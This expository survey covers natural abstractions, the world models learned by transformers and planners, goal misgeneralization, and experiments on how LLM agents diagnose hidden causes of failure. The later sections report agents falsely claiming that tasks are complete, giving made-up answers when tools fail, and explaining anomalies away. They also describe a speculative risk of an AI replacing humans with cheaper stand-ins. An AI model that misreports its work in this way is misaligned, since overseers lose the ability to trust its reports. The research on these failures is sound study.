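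The theorem allows for some error. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two majorities agree about 98 percent of the time. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

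This would help the agent that has to control temperature. If its quantum model predicts the same measurements as its classical one and fully explains the connections between them, its new variables must determine the temperature, at least approximately, even if none of them is called that. The agent still has to find out how to compute the temperature from those variables. The measurements also have to be something both models include, such as thermometer readings, rather than a list of atomic positions when the new model has no atoms.

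### When the conditions fail

Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose two cameras watch the same lamp. If both always report correctly whether it is on, the state of the lamp is a natural latent. If one camera is wrong 1 percent of the time, no exact natural latent remains, because both cameras can determine only trivial things with certainty. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) makes this point about noise in general, and *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) finds that typical pairs of variables fail the exact conditions. In the lamp example, the first camera's report is still a good approximate latent. It explains everything the two reports have in common, and the second camera's report leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the first camera's report.

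Two agents whose predictions agree only approximately can still have very different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, tiny compared with a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty.

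This rules out a general guarantee for agents whose predictions are close by that measure. The result matters less for agents who agree in practice, since the two agents here would disagree about the next message. Someone who learned that the channel was broken ought to change their concepts, even though the news takes few bits to convey. A later addition to the post gives a bound for one way of constructing the latents, but the bound gets worse as the number of observations grows.

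Wentworth and Lorell had also hoped to extend the theorem to a weaker, probabilistic kind of natural latent. They announced a proof that whenever such a latent exists, a deterministic one like those in the theorem exists too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw and left the problem open.

The agents must also divide what they observe into the same two parts, and both parts must reveal the variable that matters. Many human concerns don't fit these conditions well. For example, two photographs of a painting may both fail to show whether it is genuine. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents will share a concept like that, although they still might.

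### Whether capable minds share concepts

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the world makes those concepts useful. If so, an AI's ontology might change many times and still contain something close to what people mean by "temperature" or "tree".

Wentworth's favourite evidence is how children learn words. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he points out that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are about 2 to the power 2^1,000,000 ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and identifying the right one by trial and error would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. So the baby must already have a short list of things a word could plausibly mean, and adults must have nearly the same list. Wentworth and Lorell add that researchers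 find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and that separately trained networks can often be merged successfully.

Each of these facts has another possible explanation. Babies and adults have the same kind of brain, so they could share concepts that a different kind of mind wouldn't. Neural networks mostly learn from text and pictures that people made, so they could be picking up human concepts. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) concludes that most results point to some convergence between networks trained for similar tasks, but that its extent is unclear. Proposed causes include that training favours simple representations and that few representations can serve many tasks at once.

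Good performance doesn't require shared concepts. Wentworth concedes on the AXRP podcast that an optimal system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, with everything in between looking like noise. He expects systems to converge on shared concepts because training and evolution select for strategies that still work when the data or the system changes slightly. He also admits his theory doesn't yet cover mathematical concepts.

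The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the case of whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth replies that concepts are clusters with fuzzy edges, and that whales lie at the edge of both "fish" and "mammal". "Fish" is still more useful for predicting a whale's shape, while "mammal" is better for predicting its genes and metabolism. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the best concept depends on what someone wants to predict. Two minds with access to both clusters could still rely on different ones because they have different purposes.

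Yudkowsky, the best-known skeptic of the idea that an AI would share human concepts, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts were "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth quotes this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) as the root of most of their disagreements. In a comment under that post, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the environment that every mind has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". He considers human values heavily reflective, so an AI could share our concepts of physics and still lack the concepts in which people state their goals.

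Lucius Bushnaq argues in the same discussion that an AI needs a concept of human values, reflective or not, to predict people, because those values influence what people do. He adds that an AI can have this concept without adopting the values. Another commenter objects that what people pursue often differs from what they profess, and that perhaps neither forms a coherent whole that extends to very unfamiliar circumstances. If so, human values would, in Armstrong's terms, splinter in any sufficiently strange future, even for an AI that represented them perfectly.

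Other doubters think that human concepts are partly a product of limited brains. People treat a coin toss as random because they can't calculate the result, but a mind with enough computing power could predict it from the spin and the air currents. In an extreme version of this argument, an AI simulates everything with quantum fields and doesn't need concepts like "person" or "company". No agent inside the world could simulate the whole world this way, but a larger agent may still need different abstractions from ours. Powerful AIs might converge on the same concepts as each other rather than on human ones.

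A defender can answer that language models must constantly translate between their internal concepts and English, which strongly favors concepts that translate well. That pressure works only where there are human answers to check against. An AI could pass every such check using something that only correlated with human approval in training, and the difference between the two would appear when no human was there to judge.

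Wentworth thinks the natural abstraction hypothesis is probably right, but he gives about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right instead. In that case, he writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, people couldn't reliably give a powerful AI instructions, because their words would have no faithful translation into its concepts. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would preserve whatever fitted its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that took fewer resources to maintain. If the hypothesis is right, such instructions are at least possible, but developers would still have to make the AI pursue the shared concept rather than one that only resembled it in training. Neither Wentworth nor Yudkowsky expects current training methods to do this reliably.

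## Experiments on trained planners and learned world models

In an experiment, researchers can change one detail of a planner's world and keep everything else the same, so if the plans then fail, the change caused the failure. They can also vary the size of the change to find out how much the planner tolerates. But they choose how often the change happens, so their results don't show how often such changes occur in ordinary use. Most of these experiments use small simulated worlds, where the researchers have the full ground model and can check every plan against it.

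### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn a city's street map only from lists of turns. They used pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records to generate routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained the transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the distances, and a third from random walks around the city.

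All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all the moves they predicted were legal, meaning that a street led in that direction. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

Legal moves are weak evidence of an accurate world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

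The researchers therefore added detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move that left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on altered distances | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
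| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average roughly 40 moves. If the test trips were about as long, a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move would put at least one detour in about a third of them. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour usually made a trip fail. This network's training data contained no departures from the shortest route, which are common in random walks.

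The random-walk network was also larger than the shortest-route network and learned from about 30 times as many routes. But size and data can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on altered distances was as large as the random-walk network and learned from ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network, yet still failed.

Even the network trained on random walks seemed to encode a strange map of the city. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by its directions for 6,400 trips, adding a false street only when no real one fitted. That map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross the others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

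### A good map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map after all. Each intersection has its own pattern of activity in the network. On ordinary routes, these patterns revealed the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy at 99.6 percent of intersections. The network also uses them to choose its moves. In 200 test cases, the researchers edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. The network then chose the right move from the new position 93 percent of the time, and never did so without the edit.

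The network fails because its internal record of the taxi's location becomes unreliable. It packs the patterns for about 4,500 intersections into a small space, so they overlap. On unfamiliar trips, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another can become stronger than it. The network may then choose a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's real position. Many of these errors don't lead to illegal moves, because intersections with similar patterns tend to allow the same moves.

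The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the trips used to test the map. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which trips the researchers choose, and customers might request very few trips like these.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the success rate with frequent detours rose from 63 to 72 percent. This supports their explanation, although about three-quarters of the failures remained. Correcting a wrong map requires new information about the streets, but a planner that loses its place needs a better way to track its position.

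Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still holds for the other two networks. The same method could reliably read the position at only 13 percent of intersections for the network trained on shortest routes, and at 17 percent for the one trained on altered distances.

Researchers have since tried to improve the map by changing the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network that also learns to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk networks, one trained with this method and one without. They could read the next intersection from the network's activity for 95 percent of moves with the method and 82 percent without it, but success with detours hardly changed (78.5 versus 77.5 percent). *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026)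 reports that networks trained to predict several moves ahead cope better with detours, but its test uses only a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict well in unfamiliar cases and still fail at a different task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. In new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in those positions (R² > 0.9999).

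Newton's laws predict these positions too, but they also give the force on each planet:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further on examples of the correct forces, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three left out distance. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

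The comparison slightly favours that program. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so a network that sees only positions has little information about the masses. But this lack of information alone wouldn't make the force independent of distance.

Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that the network treated different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. That was enough for its original training, which rewarded only the next move, but it can fail on other questions, such as which player has more pieces.

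Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way positions were fed to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each with its own symbol. The network had to learn during training that neighbouring bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that the network learned to correct small errors.

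The network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it could see. The table shows how accurately the researchers could read two kinds of quantity from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the orbit | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network given 100 past positions in effect fits an ellipse and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done. A network given only two can't fit an ellipse well and instead computes something close to Newton's force. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so a designer who judged the two by their predictions would choose the one that represents force less well.

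Liu, Sanborn and colleagues made the problem easier by simulating one planet at a time around a sun of fixed mass. They also read the force from inside the network, which doesn't show that the network would use it on a new task. They speculate that the Newtonian version would perform better in situations unlike its training.

### Degrading a robot's abstractions

The networks in these experiments formed their own abstractions. *SLAP* (Liu, Li and Eysenbach, 2025), by contrast, studied a planner whose designers supply the abstractions, so researchers can damage them by known amounts. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to take an object out of a cluttered drawer. The planner describes the drawer with statements such as "this block is in the way on the left". A neighbouring object counts as in the way if it is closer to the target than w, the width of an object. The robot moves such objects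 aside before reaching for the target.

SLAP adds shortcuts that the robot learns by trial and error. For example, when a tower of blocks is in the way, an ordinary planner unstacks it one block at a time, but a robot with SLAP learns to knock the whole tower aside.

The researchers damaged the abstraction by replacing the fixed threshold w with a new random one at every step. Both planners could replan at each step.

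| Range of the threshold | Success of the ordinary planner | Success with SLAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5w to w | 54% | 92% |
| 0.75w to w | 100% | 100% |
| Always w | 100% | 100% |
| w to 2w | 63% | 0% |

A moderate error did no harm, but a larger one sharply reduced success, much as Abel and colleagues' taxi failed abruptly when they merged too many states. SLAP's upper limit is above 1.5w. With thresholds between w and 1.5w, its plans averaged 196 steps, not far above the 174 with the correct threshold.

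The direction of the error also mattered. When the threshold was too low, the planner overlooked objects that were in the way. Shortcuts helped because some led to the goal even from a wrongly described state. When the threshold was too high, the planner treated harmless objects as obstacles. The robot seldom moves anything as far as 2w from the target, so whether the target counted as blocked depended mainly on the latest random number. SLAP learns shortcuts between abstract states, and the robot could no longer reliably bring these states about.

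These errors changed at every step, so a planner that kept trying might eventually get a correct description. The delivery firm's map, by contrast, omits the same bridge every time. In another test, closer to this case, Liu, Li and Eysenbach removed the top block of a tower from the planner's model but left it in the simulated world. The ordinary planner succeeded only 2 percent of the time, because it kept reaching for the second block and getting stuck against the top one, which it couldn't represent. With SLAP, the success rate was 78 percent, because knocking over the tower works whether or not the model includes every block.

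### Targets that the agent can't reach

Abstract plans sometimes have no concrete version, as when the delivery firm's planner sent the truck down Mill Street. Learned planners can produce similar plans by generating states that don't exist. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that use a neural network to propose targets, which are states to aim for.

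In one game, the agent crosses a grid full of lava to find a sword and a shield, which it needs to defeat a monster. It can't put either item down. About 3 percent of the proposed targets were impossible, such as a scene with no agent in it. Another 5 percent were possible states that the agent could no longer reach. For example, an agent that already has the sword can't return to a state in which it has neither item.

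Even a low error rate can spoil many plans. If 8 percent of targets are unreachable, a plan made of five randomly chosen targets has a 34 percent chance of including at least one. The optimiser's curse can raise that chance if an impossible target seems to offer an easy way past the lava, because the planner favours the targets that look best. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) concludes that most agents of this type accept the targets they imagine without checking them.

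Zhao and colleagues' remedy is a separate network, called an evaluator, that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. Write D(s, g) for the number of steps from state s to target g. After each step, the evaluator moves its estimate towards

D(s, g) = 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state. D is zero once the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the game ends first. For an unreachable target, the count never gets to stop at zero, so the estimate keeps growing until the agent rejects the target.

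Agents of this kind usually learn to estimate distances from training examples whose targets are states they reached later in the same game, so they never see an unreachable target. Zhao and colleagues took half of their targets from the same game, a quarter from other games, and a quarter from states that the agent's own network had imagined.

The evaluator was tested on two planners in two games, with 20 training runs for each version. With it, the planners pursued unreachable targets significantly less often and succeeded more often on layouts they hadn't seen in training. A third agent, which learns from imagined steps, also performed better when the evaluator discarded the impossible ones.

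However, the new layouts followed the same rules as the old ones. The evaluator learns from experience what is reachable, so a change in the rules could make its estimates wrong too. An evaluator trained on the delivery firm's vans would approve a route under the low bridge for the new truck, and would need experience with the truck before it could reject that route.

### The coin at the end of the level

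An agent can also have an accurate model of its world and still pursue the wrong goal. The best-known experiment on this uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

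"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so moving the coin splintered the goal into two, in Armstrong's terms. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward doesn't make that choice wrong, since the designers never had to specify whether colour or shape mattered.

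A little variety in the training levels can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coins always appeared in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, which was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. An agent that had to find a piece of cheese in a maze kept heading for the top right corner until the area where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

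A designer can add this variety only after noticing which features always occur together. Methods for concept extrapolation aim to find the competing goals automatically when the agent enters a new environment. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested one such method, ACE, from the company Aligned AI, in *CoinRun*. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins but received no reward. ACE compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which matched "go to the right" and "get the coin". A person looked at a picture illustrating each goal and chose getting the coin. The agent then practised on the new levels with that goal as its reward.

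| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than one that always moves right and sometimes runs into the coin. ACE improved on this even without human help, and a single answer from a person added about six percentage points. The best agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the problem as solved. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the standard agent never trained on levels with moved coins.

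ACE could separate the two goals because the agent explored levels where achieving one no longer meant achieving the other, and mistakes there did no harm. The delivery firm's program could use the same approach to find two meanings of "delivered", but only after its data included some parcels left in lockers.

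## Experiments on AI agents facing hidden causes of failure

Most of the planners in the experiments described so far had no general way to investigate why a plan had failed. AI agents built on large language models can investigate by looking at camera images, running code, calling other programs and reasoning in words about an unexpected result. Several experiments from 2026 test whether they do so when their plan fails because of something they didn't know about.

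To recover from such a failure, an AI agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, change its plan and report truthfully what happened. Suppose an agent is driving the delivery firm's truck and has to stop at the low bridge. It might notice the delay but blame congestion, understand the problem but try the same road the next day, or drive home and record the parcels as delivered. These failures need different remedies, but a test that only counts delivered parcels can't tell them apart.

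### Slips and traps

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in control of a simulated robot arm and set them 40 tasks, each with three variants. They distinguish slips from traps. A slip is a small movement error, such as a missed grasp. It resembles ordinary noise, and repeating the action usually fixes it. A trap is a hidden cause that defeats the obvious strategy every time, which makes it a small breakdown of an abstraction. For example, if a key turns only anticlockwise, an agent that keeps turning it clockwise never opens the lock.

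The researchers confirmed that every variant was solvable by writing a program that had information about the hidden cause and completed the task. A second program, which lacked this information, fell into the trap. The AI agents received only the goal. After each command they got two camera images and a reading of the arm's position, but they learned whether they had succeeded only when they declared the attempt finished or ran out of moves. They had up to three attempts, and in 34 of the tasks, the scene was reset after a failure, with the same trap in place.

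OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0 percent of the 120 variants, and within three attempts in 86.7 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 47.5 and 82.5 percent, not a statistically significant difference from GPT-6 Astra. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 7.5 and 24.2 percent. Even the best agents rarely avoided errors. GPT-6 Astra completed only 6.7 percent of the variants without a mistake, and most of its first-attempt successes included a repair.

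First-attempt success depended heavily on the kind of trap:

| Kind of trap | Example | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned movements | The gripper always lands slightly off target | 89% | 100% |
| Disturbed objects | Lifting a bottle knocks a box off the tray | 70% | 67% |
| Impossible strategy | A card is too thin to pick up while it lies flat | 92% | 75% |
| Misjudged geometry | A clear lid covers an apparently open box | 20% | 20% |
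| Misjudged physics | One end of a card is secretly weighted | 33% | 33% |
| Several traps in one task | A gripper offset, a thin card and an unbalanced tray | 28% | 22% |

An agent can also succeed on a later attempt by luck. To measure this, Xie and colleagues compared agents that kept their history with fresh agents that knew nothing of the earlier attempts. On the tasks that reset, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 45 percent on the first attempt. Within three attempts, it rose to 62 percent with fresh agents and 86 percent when the agent kept its history. The figures for Opus 5.5 were 44, 58 and 79 percent. For both models, about 60 percent of the improvement with history came from remembering earlier attempts, and the rest came from trying again.

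The earlier images accounted for only part of the improvement from memory. Of the 57 variants that Opus 5.5 failed at first, fresh agents solved 14 with no memory, 22 with those images, and 29 with the images, the robot's status messages and the results of the attempts. Agents that also kept their own commands, notes and reasoning solved 36.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Agents notice explicit errors much more reliably than wrong answers. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six older or smaller language models software tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In the failure trials, one tool call was made to return either an error message or a plausible but false value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message and 58.8 percent of those with a false value. They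 also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections may be false alarms.

Models that noticed problems more often didn't always change their plans more often. Kraishan compared three models designed to reason at length with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often, yet changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. These rates come from what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

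Past success can make a change harder to notice. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents use simple calendar, task-list and mail services, then changed one detail without telling them. In one case, the researchers renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted requests with the old name, but ignored that field and saved the event with nobody invited.

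| Documentation | Success with no experience | Success with experience of the current version | Success with experience of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Agents without experience usually looked up how the service worked when they needed to. Experienced agents did so in at most 6 percent of runs, and usually repeated a request that had worked before. One noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field called duration_minutes, but used it anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before." The success rate of the six models, which were not the strongest available, fell from 46 percent after one earlier task to 26 percent after ten. Kummerfeld and Danks found a similar pattern in statistical methods, where a long stable record can delay detection of a change.

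Outdated information does less harm when it causes a visible error. According to *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), a coding agent that follows an outdated path or command gets an error, recovers and still delivers a correct fix, whereas the calendar produced no error.

### Finding the cause

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the robot agents failed because they didn't know the cause or because they couldn't carry out a solution. They took each model's own failed first attempts at eight tasks involving misjudged geometry or physics. A fresh agent received the record of a failed attempt and one chance to do better, with varying amounts of extra information:

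| What the agent learned | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also how far the result was from the goal | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

For Opus 5.5, learning the cause removed almost all the failures, which suggests that diagnosis was the main obstacle. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, also had trouble with the movements. It held on to the object in only 30 percent of its first grasps, compared with 68 percent for Opus 5.5. Xie and colleagues suggest that Opus did slightly worse with a ready-made repair because it followed the steps too rigidly, but the difference is only three runs out of 30.

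The experiment doesn't completely separate finding the cause from choosing a remedy, because some causes make the remedy obvious. In the task with the clear lid, the agent has to put two blue cubes into a box. An agent that reads the hint learns that a cube released over the box stops on the lid, and removing the lid is then the obvious next step.

Four models made 36 attempts without the hint, and none removed the lid. In one retry, Opus 5.5 lowered a cube towards the box, and the arm stopped about two centimetres too high. The agent concluded that the cube had hit the box's front wall, so it moved the cube slightly and tried again. When the arm stopped at the same height, it decided that the cube must be on the floor of the box. Another copy of Opus 5.5, which had learned about the lid, first lowered the empty gripper to find the obstruction, then pushed the lid off and put the cubes inside.

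In 51 percent of the attempts where GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 missed the cause, they attributed the problem to small movement errors, and in 33 percent they treated the anomaly as a normal part of the scene. The navigation program made a similar mistake when it attributed the stopped truck to congestion, but it did so because it had no hypothesis about low bridges. Opus 5.5 can represent a transparent lid, since it could deal with one as soon as someone mentioned it, but it didn't consider a lid unprompted.

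### Changing the plan

Agents sometimes repeated a bad choice even when the failure was easy to see. In one task, a thin card lies on a shelf, and one end is heavier than it looks. If the agent slides it out heavy end first, the card tips off. After this happened, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid out the same end again in 10 of 11 retries. In another task, one of four boxes is an empty carton that collapses under weight. After a collapse, the next attempt also ended in a collapse in 15 of 17 cases. The agents typically adjusted their speed or aim, which would have helped if the failure had been a slip.

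The agents also seldom repaired damage to work they had already done, and they rarely rechecked a step once they had ticked it off in their plan. For example, after placing three blocks on their marks, an agent might sweep them away by opening the lid of a nearby box. In the 13 tasks where the researchers tracked such steps, Opus 5.5 undid an earlier step in 36 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 did so in about half. The three models restored everything they had undone in only 10 to 32 percent of those attempts.

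An agent can also change its plan successfully but wastefully. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so they had to learn what each one did by trying it. Between tasks, the benchmark reassigned seven of the names in a cycle without telling the agents. If an agent calls A and gets the tool it used to know as B, it can find the missing tool quickly by calling B next and continuing along the chain. This takes at most six extra calls if the agent already knows all the tools.

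Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 test runs despite the changes. But it followed the chain at only 14.1 percent of opportunities, compared with 10.6 percent for random choices, and used about 7.5 times as many extra actions as the chain would need on average. Allowing more reasoning raised its completion rate from 60 to 100 percent without making it follow the chain more often. It mostly became better at searching, which is practical only when a wrong guess leads to just one more call.

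### Reporting what happened

The failure is hard to see in two of the robot tasks, the one with the clear lid and one in which a phone has transparent ends that make it too long for the box that seems to fit it. Agents claimed success on 85 percent of their failed attempts at these tasks. In 69 percent of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away.

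The false reports therefore often followed from a wrong diagnosis, and they aren't evidence that the agents meant to deceive anyone. But the agents also claimed more certainty than their evidence justified. Opus 5.5 reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified" while two of them lay on the lid. Only 14 percent of the false claims were made by an agent that had looked at the scene after letting go of the last object.

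The software agents made the same kind of false report. When the documentation was complete, the agents in *Experience Rot* reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs, though they could have discovered the failure by asking the service what it had stored. In 94 of the 97 runs where an agent made an outdated request and then checked the stored result, the error was corrected. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents confidently gave a made-up answer in 6 to 26 percent of runs with a faulty tool. They were more likely to do this when a tool returned partial data, and more likely to admit failure when it rejected the request outright.

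### What instructions can change

Xie and colleagues turned their findings into five written rules, called LEAF-Lite, and added them to an agent's instructions:

1. Test an assumption with a small, reversible movement before doing anything that is hard to undo.
2. Look again after releasing an object, and check every part of the goal before claiming success.
3. After each completed step, check all the earlier ones.
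4. After a failed attempt, write down the facts and change at least one important choice, not just the speed or aim.
5. Don't explain anomalies away.

They tested the rules on GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model:

| Measure | Without the rules | With LEAF-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Success within three attempts | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Undone steps restored | 25% | 60% |
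| False claims of completion | 22% | 14% |

The agent also used about 30 percent less text. The improvement on the first attempt was only six of the 120 variants, so the rules helped mostly after the agent had learned that it had failed. Xie and colleagues wrote the rules after studying failures on these same tasks, so the rules may work less well on other tasks, even though they mention none of these by name.

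Other instructions to be careful helped much less. When Kraishan asked two models to check briefly whether each tool result was what they expected, the models detected no more false values than before. When Xie and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to verify every part of the goal on tasks with hard-to-see failures, its success rose only from 0 to 13 percent, compared with 88 percent when it knew the cause.

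Xu, Yin and colleagues compared several additions to the request in their experiment with changed services:

| Addition to the request | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

With complete documentation, giving agents a version number and a notice that the service had changed raised success only to 50 percent. Reading the documentation solved the problem only if it contained the answer. Reading back the result worked whether or not the documentation did, but took more than twice as many calls to the model.

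The instructions that helped most made the agent collect new evidence, from the documentation or from the stored result. Kraishan's prompt asked the agent to judge the same false value again, which didn't help much. Similarly, looking again at a transparent lid helps less than pressing on it with the gripper. The studies used different models and tasks, so new evidence is only a tentative explanation for the difference.

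### Games with unknown rules

Agents do far better when they know from the start that they don't understand the situation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The test scores each level by comparing the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so a player that finishes only after a long search gets a low score (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

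In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 percent and GPT-6.2 100 percent. Better models account for only part of this rise. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes a threefold gain to changes in how the test ran its model. As with the robot tasks, keeping a record of earlier reasoning made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent when the system also preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

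With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of game levels, but it solved only 20 percent of the robot tasks with misjudged geometry on its first attempt. The scores aren't directly comparable because the robot tasks also require vision and precise movement. Players also expect to explore an unfamiliar game, whereas an agent has no reason to test whether a box that looks open really is.

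Mystery Blocksworld is an older test that disguises Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks, so that a model is less likely to recognise it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) describes how the test replaces the name of every action and property with an uninformative symbol. "Stack" might become "x7", but the same sequence of actions still solves the problem. The renaming doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, but early language models did very badly on it, which suggested that they relied more on familiar words than on the structure of the problem.

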